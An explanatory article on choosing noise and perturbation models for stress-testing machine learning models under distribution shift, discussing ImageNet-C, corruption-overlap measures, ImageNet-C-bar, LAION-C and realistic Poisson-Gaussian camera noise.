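# Choosing noise and perturbation models for stress-testing machine learning systems under distribution shift

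## What is a perturbation model, and what can a stress test with it show?

A machine learning model learns a task from examples, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them, or loan applications with a record of who repaid. Developers usually hold back some examples and report the share of these that the trained model gets right as its accuracy. That figure holds for new inputs only as far as they resemble the old ones. When hospitals buy new scanners or customers change their habits, accuracy can fall well below the reported figure. A stress test checks for such a drop beforehand by running the model on inputs that deliberately differ from the examples it learned from. Testers often make these inputs by altering ones they already have. A perturbation model is the rule for altering them, together with the distribution of the rule's settings.

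Held-out examples alone cannot show how a model will perform under distribution shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting state. The models scored about equally well on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, in tasks including medical imaging, language and health records.

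### How data can shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer, the label. The training distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each pair in the data the model learned from. The deployment distribution gives the same for the pairs that the model meets in use. Any such distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

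Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes but the relation $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons, where the images look different but a cat is still labeled as a cat.

Label shift changes how often each label occurs, $P(y)$, but not what the inputs for each label look like. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, created label shift by building a test set of handwritten digits with about 34% zeros and only 2% each of sevens, eights and nines.

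Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or loan policy as the usual case. After such a change, applicants with the same income and debts default at a different rate than before, so a model that was accurate on last year's applicants mispredicts default risk for this year's.

Shifts also differ in where the shifted data come from. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) worked with ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They call a shift natural if the new test set contains only unmodified images. One example is ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating the original procedure. A shift is synthetic if the tester modifies existing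 images, for instance by adding simulated fog.

Synthetic shifts are popular largely because they take less work to test. A natural-shift test requires someone to collect and label new data, whereas a synthetic one reuses existing labels, as *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) points out. However, the tester has to decide what the synthetic shift looks like.

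### A perturbation model is a choice of test distribution

In symbols, a perturbation model turns a labelled example $(x,y)$ into

$$x' = T(x,s,z), \qquad y' = y.$$

Here $T$ is the rule, $s$ is the severity, or how strongly the rule alters the input, and $z$ is the randomness. For Gaussian noise on an image, the rule is $x' = x + sz$, where $z$ contains a separate random number from a bell curve for each pixel and $s$ sets the size of the noise. For typing errors, $s$ could be the share of characters that change, and $z$ would pick the characters and their replacements. The altered input keeps the original label.

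To make a test case, the tester draws an example from the held-out data, draws a severity and a value of $z$, and applies $T$. Doing this many times gives a sample from a new distribution:

$$Q(x',y) = \int K(x'\mid x)\,P(x,y)\,dx,$$

where $K(x'\mid x)$ is the probability density with which the rule turns $x$ into $x'$ when $s$ and $z$ vary as the tester has specified. D'Amour and colleagues define a shifted test distribution in the same way, as the distribution of $(T(x),y)$ when $(x,y)$ comes from the training distribution. All of the tester's choices sit inside $K$. So a score on perturbed data is simply the model's accuracy under $Q$, and it is informative about deployment to the extent that $Q$ resembles the deployment distribution in the respects that matter to the model.

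The measured accuracy can depend heavily on the distribution of $s$, even when the model and the rule $T$ stay the same. Suppose a model is 90% accurate under light noise and 50% accurate under heavy noise. A test with equal amounts of light and heavy noise gives 70% accuracy. If only one input in twenty has heavy noise and the rest have light noise, the figure is 88%.

The distribution of $z$ also affects how the image changes. The formula $x + sz$ produces grain if every pixel gets its own random number, but makes the whole picture lighter or darker if all pixels share one.

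Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built this idea into their definition of corruption robustness, which is the average accuracy over a set of corruptions, each weighted by a probability meant to approximate its real-world frequency. Their image benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption at five severities. Scores on such benchmarks usually give every type and severity the same weight. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) objects to this because natural phenomena differ widely in frequency and consequences. Equal weighting is also an assumption about deployment that usually hasn't been checked.

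Because a perturbation model copies the label, it cannot produce a label shift, whatever the choice of $T$. Integrating $Q(x',y)$ over $x'$ gives $Q(y)=P(y)$, so the test has the same mix of labels as the original data. To test a label shift, the tester has to resample the examples, as Zhang and colleagues did with their digits.

Copying the old label also assumes that it is still correct. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) makes this assumption explicit for corrupted images, and it is reasonable for a slightly blurred cat. It is less safe for tabular records. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. One month, the recorded listening activity falls. If subscribers really are listening less, more of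 them will leave. If a failed join between two database tables has replaced the activity with zeros, subscribers are as likely to stay as before. The recorded inputs can shift in the same way in both cases, but keeping the old labels is right only in the second.

Leest and colleagues measured how much a wrong assumption about the shift affects estimates of a model's F1 score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms). A method that moves the inputs and keeps the labels had an average error of 0.05 when the cause was a failed join and 0.41 when it was a change in behaviour. A method that reweights the old examples, assuming covariate shift, had the opposite pattern, with an average error of 0.16 for the failed join and 0.01 for the change in behaviour. These were simulated changes to one dataset, so the exact sizes are only a rough guide, but the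 reversal is what we would expect from the argument.

Even where copying is right, a perturbation can change the relation between the recorded input and the label. Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers. Of the 100 with no activity, 60 will leave, and of the 900 active ones, 90 will. A failed join then writes zeros for half of the active group, so the records show 550 inactive subscribers, of whom 60 + 45 = 105 will leave. Among people *recorded* as inactive, the rate of leaving has dropped from 60% to 19%, though nobody's behaviour has changed. This is therefore not a covariate shift in the recorded data. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) discusses the general problem that the covariate-shift property can disappear when a transformation of the inputs loses information. Heavy blur and strong noise also lose information, so they can cause the same problem.

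### What the test is for

People run stress tests to estimate how accurate a model will be in use, to choose between models, or to find inputs that make a model fail. A test can be good for one purpose and bad for another, so each purpose needs its own measure of success.

Start with estimation. For model $i$, let the predicted drop $\hat d_i$ be its ordinary accuracy minus its accuracy on perturbed data, and let the real drop $d_i$ be its ordinary accuracy minus its accuracy in deployment. Over $n$ models, the mean absolute error is

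$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\hat d_i - d_i\right|.$$

Counting how often $\hat d_i$ and $d_i$ have the same sign is also useful, because performance does not always fall. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tested classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The classifiers did better on images from one make of scanner than on images from the make they were trained on, and simple perturbations such as changes in brightness and contrast did not predict the improvement.

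For choosing between models the size of the drop matters less than the order. The Pearson correlation measures how closely predicted and real drops follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat d_i-\bar{\hat d})(d_i-\bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat d_i-\bar{\hat d})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages over models. The Kendall correlation uses only the order. Take every pair of models, count the pairs that the test and the deployment data put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($D$), and, if there are no ties, compute $\tau = (C-D)/(C+D)$. Both statistics run from −1 to 1.

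You can't tell from either of them whether the predicted drops are the right size. The numbers below are invented, with accuracies in percent and drops in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on perturbed data | Accuracy in deployment | Predicted drop | Real drop | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 | 78 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 88 | 82 | 70 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| C | 86 | 78 | 62 | 8 | 24 | 16 |

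The test ranks the models correctly and predicts the direction of every change. Both correlations are exactly 1. But every real drop is three times the predicted one, and the mean absolute error is 12 points. A buyer who only wants the best of the three models can rely on this test. A hospital that requires 75% accuracy in use would approve all three based on the test, but two of them would fall below 75% in use.

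The opposite can happen too. Suppose another test predicts drops of 19, 18 and 17 points for the same models. Its mean absolute error is only 4.7 points, but it ranks the drops in reverse order, and both correlations are −1. It still ranks the *accuracies* correctly (71, 70 and 69%), because the models that started with higher accuracy still have higher accuracy after the predicted drops.

A tester who reports a ranking of models has to say what the ranking measures. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with one model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy fell almost three times as far. They propose measuring effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on unshifted data predicts.

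Patterns like the one in the table occur in real data. Stammel and colleagues also simulated a change of scanner for mammograms. Their synthetic images predicted the direction of the resulting change in 96% of the combinations of model and scanner, but underestimated its size, particularly for one older scanner. Under natural shifts, model rankings also tend to change less than absolute scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, note that models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the recreated ImageNet test than on the original, but their ranking stayed the same. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024), which resampled two existing datasets, found that the data distribution affected rankings less than absolute scores. These two results are encouraging for comparing models, but neither involves a perturbation model, and a synthetic test could still get the order wrong.

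Finding failures is a different task, because the tester has good reason to look where they are most common. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested a BMW prototype that describes the inside of a car from a camera image. The system got at least one detail wrong in 30% of cases when rendered scenes were chosen at random, and in 62% when a search steered towards difficult scenes (similar to the worst-case search that some testers use on single inputs). Neither percentage estimates how often the system fails on the road, and the second depends on how intensive the search was.

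The relevant measure for this purpose is the number of failures found that also occur in use. It helps to count causes as well as wrong answers, since a hundred errors may come from one fault. Zhang and colleagues group similar mistakes into clusters for this reason. The most direct check is to reproduce the failures outside the test. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that *SaFUZZ*, a tool for testing small drones, found six faults in simulation, and that field tests reproduced four of them. The other two came from differences between the simulator and the real aircraft.

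Where field tests are too expensive, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid if it recurs in three driving simulators. This filters out failures caused by the quirks of a single simulator, but not those caused by a flaw all three share.

General agreement between test and reality is a poor measure of whether the failures found in a test recur in reality. Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 of their rendered scenes in a real car and found that the system's answers were right in both versions or wrong in both for 89% of the details they compared. The scenes included ones that the system had passed, and every detail it got right in both versions raised the figure. If 950 of 1,000 such comparisons were right in both versions and the other 50 were wrong only in the rendered one, agreement would be 95% even though none of the failures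 recurred in the real car.

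## How do researchers pick the perturbations for a test suite?

Researchers mostly choose the perturbations for a test suite by judgement. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, observe that researchers usually select corruptions arbitrarily, with no objective criterion for which ones belong in a benchmark. Researchers who give reasons say that a perturbation has a physical cause, differs from the others in the suite, or was not used in training. How easy a perturbation is to program also affects the choice.

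### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Many later image suites follow the pattern of ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* divides its 15 corruptions into four groups and adds one extra corruption to each:

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
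| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Color saturation |

Most of these corruptions occur in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong color) can come from bit errors, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Where possible, a corruption also varies randomly within each of its five severity levels, so that no two images get the same fog.

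The extra corruptions are for tuning. If researchers compared versions of a model on the 15 test corruptions while developing it, the final score would overstate the model's robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 for the same reason, though they allow training on other distortions.

They justify their selection by saying that the corruptions are frequent in natural images and "diverse and numerous", so a model that improves on them should be more robust in general. They also wanted a fixed suite to stop researchers from picking whichever corruptions suit their own method. But they relied on judgement, not measurement, for how frequent each corruption is and how much the corruptions differ in their effect on models.

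The scoring involves another choice. For a classifier $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

where $E_{s,c}^f$ is the share of images that $f$ gets wrong at severity $s$, and AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, so AlexNet scores 100% and lower is better.

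AlexNet's error rate, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changes in brightness. ResNet-50, a stronger classifier from 2015, has corruption errors of 80% and 57% on these two corruptions, so its own error rates are about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% and 0.57 × 56.5 = 32.2%. Its mCE would be 68.5% if the suite had only these two corruptions, but it is 76.7% over all 15.

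The choice of baseline affects how much each corruption counts, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet. One more percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness but only 1.1 points for Gaussian noise, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness. Suppose a rival model makes 10 points fewer errors than ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise and 7 points more under brightness. Its average error rate is lower (50.0% against 51.5%), but its mean corruption error (mCE) over the two corruptions is higher (69.1% against 68.5%). The baseline can therefore determine which of two similar models scores better.

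A low mCE can also result from high accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore report a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error rate before dividing. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, this gives (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5), or about 104%. Its relative mCE over the whole suite is 105%. ResNet-50 is much more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images, but by this measure it loses slightly more accuracy when corruption is added.

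### Physical cause and variety

Far more perturbations have a physical cause than one test suite can include. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) chose three with unrelated mechanisms: cloud with its shadow, which hides part of the scene; motion blur, which comes from the satellite's movement; and sensor noise, which arises in the detector. They tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier to use. Some of the encoders had learned from satellite and aerial images and others from ordinary photographs.

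The reasoning is that an effect seen under all three cannot come from a quirk of one. Lehmann and colleagues were mainly interested in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Almost every model became overconfident under all three perturbations, and the overconfidence grew with severity. If they had used only cloud, readers could have attributed the overconfidence to something specific to clouds.

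Their results also show how much a conclusion can depend on a single perturbation. Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, was the best calibrated of the 16 under moderate and heavy cloud, but only average under motion blur. At the middle severity, mean accuracy fell from 84% to 66% under motion blur, 34% under cloud and 15% under sensor noise. The Kendall correlation between the accuracy rankings on clean and perturbed images was 0.39 under cloud at that severity and 0.05 under sensor noise. With only 16 encoders these correlations are imprecise. Many encoders were also close to guessing under sensor noise, and the order of models that are nearly guessing doesn't mean much. (How strong to make a perturbation is a separate choice.)

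Three unrelated mechanisms are still a small sample. All three remove detail from the image, so an effect they share could come from the loss of detail and might not appear under a different kind of shift, such as a change of season. Lehmann and colleagues note that real satellite images degrade in more ways than their three simulations cover.

The task also limits which perturbations can be used. Lehmann and colleagues left out the cloud perturbation when they tested segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. One of their segmentation datasets is for marking clouds, so adding synthetic clouds would have made the existing labels wrong.

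Unrelated causes do not guarantee that perturbations test different things. Low light and bit errors have little to do with each other, but a model that copes with one of the resulting kinds of noise tends to cope with the other. Laugros and colleagues propose a way to measure this. They train three copies of a network: a standard one on clean images, $m_1$ with corruption $c_1$ added to half of its training images, and $m_2$ with $c_2$ added in the same way. The robustness score $R_c^m$ is the accuracy of model $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap of the two corruptions is then

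$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction is the gain in robustness to $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the gain from training on $c_2$ itself. Suppose training on motion blur raises the robustness score for motion blur from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on defocus blur raises it to 0.6. The fraction is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the fraction in the other direction is 0.7, the overlap is 0.6. The overlap is 0 when training on either corruption doesn't improve robustness to the other, and a corruption has an overlap of 1 with itself.

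For ImageNet-C, the overlaps were largest among the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. These are eight of the 15 corruptions, so a model can get a low mean corruption error (mCE) largely by handling damage to fine texture. Laugros and colleagues checked this on four models that other researchers had trained to be robust. The models' mCE was 10 to 22 points lower than a standard ResNet-50's on those eight corruptions, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven.

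They also found two simple corruptions that had no overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One paints a border of a single shade around the image, and the other covers a random square. Three of the four robust models did worse than the standard one on both. A good ImageNet-C score therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to something as ordinary as an object blocking part of the view.

Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a suite only if it overlaps with none already there. This rule helps a suite cover as many weaknesses as possible, but it is less suited to estimating accuracy in use. Images from a camera on a moving vehicle, for example, may have several kinds of blur and hardly any of the other corruptions, so an unbalanced suite may give a better estimate. The method also takes a lot of computation, since measuring the overlaps for ImageNet-C required thirty trained models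 and two weeks on one graphics processor. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* instead looks for suites that track natural shifts.

Researchers rarely list ease of coding among their criteria, but it affects which perturbations they consider. Lehmann and colleagues made their clouds with an existing software library and their motion blur by averaging between 3 and 21 neighboring pixels in a row. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, adapted filters and noise patterns they found online. Reusing existing code is a sensible way to save work, but real problems that nobody has turned into a filter are likely to be missing from the suite. Mintun and colleagues mention that glare might cause a driving system to fail even if it does well on the common benchmarks.

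### Resemblance to the training augmentations

Many methods for making image models robust rely on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. If the alterations include the test corruptions, a good score is weak evidence that the model handles corruptions in general. Researchers therefore usually remove the test corruptions from their augmentations, but Mintun and colleagues showed that this is not enough to make the score reliable evidence of general robustness.

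Their first demonstration used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained several models, each with a different type of augmentation, and tested them all on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The models trained with geometric changes, such as shifting the image sideways, did much better than a model without augmentation, whereas models trained with color changes did no better. The geometric changes helped because the augmentation procedure often overlays several altered copies of an image, and overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

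To measure resemblance in general, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to compare two image transformations that may have quite different code. They took a network trained with only standard augmentation and used its last hidden layer, which represents each image $x$ as a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$. They then described a transformation $t$ by how far it moves these numbers on average over a sample of images:

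$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right].$$

Two transformations are similar if they move the numbers in a similar way. Next, for each corruption, they averaged $f$ over 100 random versions to get a central point. Finally, they drew 100,000 augmentations from a training scheme and measured the distance from that central point to the closest one:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|.$$

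Here $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the distributions of augmentations and corruptions, and $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of sampled augmentations. They call this the minimal sample distance.

The researchers use the closest augmentation because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption grew steadily, but the error rate and the minimal sample distance stayed low until that share was almost zero.

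They then trained models with 512 augmentation schemes, one for each combination of nine basic image changes, and compared each scheme's distance from a corruption with the model's error on that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, and it was 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), so the distance does not reliably predict error for every corruption.

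If resemblance explains part of the gains on ImageNet-C, those gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar. They started with 30 new corruptions and assembled 100,000 candidate suites of ten. On every candidate suite, a model with standard augmentation had an average error within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this restriction, the search for dissimilar corruptions might have found only the hardest ones. They then kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C, including checkerboard patterns, concentric waves, sparkles and a distortion like that of light passing through water. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation scheme performed.

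The table compares the two suites. Each gain is the reduction in error, in percentage points, relative to the model with standard augmentation.

| Training augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of common image edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (images with altered textures) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
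| AugMix (overlaid edited copies) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain is smaller on the new suite. The last row comes from a model with different training settings, so its gains are approximate. Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its advantage when the test excludes corruptions that resemble its noise patches, while AugMix keeps more than half.

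Mintun and colleagues tested whether the new corruptions are harder for robust models of any kind, using five strong models that do not depend mainly on augmentation. Three had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one was about level, and one was 1.1 points worse. This supports the explanation by resemblance, but Stylized-ImageNet does not fit it, because its gain shrank by two thirds even though it looks unlike any of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

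The new suite also has a weakness, as its creators point out. All the augmentation schemes did much better than the standard model on blue noise, which is similar in concept to the impulse noise in ImageNet-C. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the standard model, so these two corruptions out of ten account for nearly all of both schemes' apparent benefit.

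Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions like ordinary data, with some for developing a method and a separate, dissimilar set for the final test. They think the four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve as that test set.

### Corruptions that web-scale models have already seen

Models trained on images from the web have a similar problem, although nobody chose which distortions to include in their training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images, and easily found examples resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They conclude that noise, blur and the other ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on such data. One of these models may do well on ImageNet-C because it has learned to cope with new distortions, or only because it saw similar images in training.

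Whether it matters that a model was trained on a test distortion depends on what the test is for. If a traffic camera has to work in fog, its operator should test it in fog, even if the training data contained plenty of fog, because that training will help in use just as it helps in the test. The overlap is a problem when someone reads the score as evidence about distortions that were not in the training data.

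To test for that, Li and colleagues chose six artificial distortions rather than realistic ones. They expected these distortions to be very rare even on the web, and chose them to test abilities relevant to recognizing objects, such as putting together a whole from its parts. The suite has 16 broad classes with 273 images each, and applying the six distortions at five intensities gives about 131,000 test images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and 19 people classified a share of the images in a laboratory. For each distortion, the table gives the accuracy of EVA-G, the highest-scoring model they list, and the best human score.

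| Distortion | What it does | EVA-G (%) | Best human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar color | 48.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short colored strokes | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its color channels | 70.8 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 97.2 | 63.4 |
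| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small pieces of other pictures | 53.4 | 35.7 |

EVA-G averages 67.5%, against 55.2% for the best human scores. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet gets 19.9%, so scores on the suite vary widely between models. The suite also ranks models differently from ImageNet-C. Across 40 models that do reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the Kendall correlation between the two suites is 0.66. If there are no ties, this means they order about 83% of model pairs the same way.

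The evidence that these distortions are unfamiliar is less direct. Models perform worse on them than on the ImageNet-C corruptions, but a familiar distortion can also be hard if it is strong enough. Li and colleagues also compared the datasets using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the mean and spread of their features. LAION-C is about 70 from the LAION images and ImageNet-C about 40. However, Mintun and colleagues found that distances between averages can miss a small number of similar training images, which may be enough for a model to learn from. The Glitched distortion, for instance, was inspired by an existing open-source tool, so similar images may well be online. The comparison makes it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, but it can't show that a model has never seen anything similar.

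Choosing perturbations for their strangeness also makes it harder to know whether the correct answer is still recoverable. Li and colleagues checked by training a model on about 336,000 images with the same six distortions. At the highest intensity, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 19% to 90%, so the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object. On stickers it reached only 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing. The stickers cover about 92% of the object at that intensity, and Li and colleagues suspect that models that still answer correctly rely on the remaining background.

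## What does independent Gaussian noise leave out?

The simplest perturbation model for numerical inputs is the Gaussian noise introduced earlier. For an input with $d$ values, the formula is

$$x'_i = x_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2) \ \text{ independently for } i = 1,\dots,d.$$

The draws are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the only setting, so it also determines the severity.

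Testers like independent Gaussian noise because it takes one line of code and works on any images, sound or sensor readings, though text needs a different perturbation, such as typing errors, because letters are not quantities. Gaussian noise is also easy to analyze. If a model computes a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the noise in the result is Gaussian too, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$.

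Gaussian noise remains a common test. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) uses it on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, with $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The test clips values outside this scale, so the result is no longer quite Gaussian. At $\sigma = 1$, a mid-gray value has a 62% chance of becoming exactly 0 or 1. Strong Gaussian noise therefore starts to resemble salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The paper tests salt-and-pepper noise separately.

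### Noise that depends on the signal

In a real camera, the amount of noise depends on the brightness. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that receives 100 photons on average will record a few more or fewer in any one exposure. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. This part of the noise is called shot noise. The electronics add read noise, which is present even with the lens cap on. The Poisson-Gaussian model combines the two:

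$$x' = \operatorname{clip}(\beta_1 K + r), \qquad K \sim \text{Poisson}(y/\beta_1), \qquad r \sim \mathcal N(0,\beta_2).$$

Here $y$ is the noise-free brightness of the pixel, between 0 and 1. Before clipping, the recorded value has mean $y$ and variance $\beta_1 y + \beta_2$.

In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) measured both parameters for several consumer cameras. For a Sony A7R at its lowest sensitivity, $\beta_1$ is about $2\times10^{-5}$ and $\beta_2$ is about $10^{-8}$. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of 0.0032 in a pixel at half the maximum brightness and 0.00046 in a pixel at 1% of the maximum. Relative to the pixel's brightness, the noise is weaker in the brighter pixel (0.6% against 4.6%), but its standard deviation is seven times larger, so noise with a single $\sigma$ cannot match both pixels.

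Plötz and Roth tested whether the difference between real and artificial Gaussian noise matters for denoisers, programs that remove noise from photographs. Researchers had mostly compared denoisers on clean images with artificial Gaussian noise added. Plötz and Roth instead photographed 50 scenes twice, once at low sensitivity with a long exposure, which gives an almost noise-free picture, and once at high sensitivity with a short exposure. They corrected for small shifts in position and lighting, then ran eight denoisers on 1,000 crops from the noisy pictures and compared the results with the low-noise versions.

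The table shows the scores of five of the denoisers in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is one tenth as large. For the last column, Plötz and Roth first applied a transformation that makes the noise variance roughly equal at every brightness.

| Denoiser | Year | Raw sensor values | After equalizing the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 2007 | 46.63 | 47.14 |
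| MLP | 2012 | 42.70 | 45.70 |
| NCSR | 2013 | 42.86 | 47.06 |
| WNNM | 2014 | 46.29 | 47.10 |
| TNRD | 2015 | 44.98 | 45.69 |

Several newer methods had beaten BM3D in tests with Gaussian noise, but BM3D performed best of all eight methods on the raw photographs. NCSR left about 2.4 times as much squared error as BM3D. It almost matched BM3D once the noise variance was made equal across brightness levels, which suggests that most of the gap came from the link between noise and brightness. MLP and TNRD, which were trained on images with Gaussian noise, stayed about 1.4 decibels behind BM3D.

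The strength of the noise may also have contributed. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the real noise had an average standard deviation of about 2.7, while most earlier tests used at least 10.

*Poisson2Gaussian* (2026) compares Poisson noise with two kinds of Gaussian noise of the same overall strength, one whose variance changes with brightness and one whose variance is constant. In experiments with four denoising networks, the skew of the Poisson distribution mattered most at low photon counts, while the changing variance mattered more at higher counts.

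In very dark scenes, even a model that combines shot noise with Gaussian read noise is too simple. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) lists banding, dark shading and the rounding of values as other components a realistic model needs. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) adds that noise levels vary between pixels on the same sensor, so using one variance for the whole sensor is also an approximation.

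A camera's software can also complicate the noise. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, calibrated noise models for two Sony cameras and for the main and telephoto cameras of an iPhone 11 Pro. They took pairs of photographs of an evenly lit blank surface. Subtracting one photograph from the other leaves only noise, and plotting its variance against brightness $y$ should give the straight line $\beta_1 y + \beta_2$.

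This worked for the Sonys, but on the iPhone the noise appeared to stop growing at high sensitivity settings, which is physically impossible. Photographs of textured objects at the same settings had plenty of noise, so Bhatt and Kaiser concluded that the phone smooths blank areas even in its supposedly raw files. The problem did not show up in the fit to the line, which explained 99.95% of the variation in the iPhone data at one high setting.

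Bhatt and Kaiser then corrected their models using textured pictures. They ran a denoiser on synthetic and real noise, and the gap between its performance on the two was 54% to 64% smaller when the synthetic noise came from their models than when it came from manufacturers' noise profiles. Those profiles already use the Poisson-Gaussian formula, so a realistic formula is not enough if its parameters are wrong.

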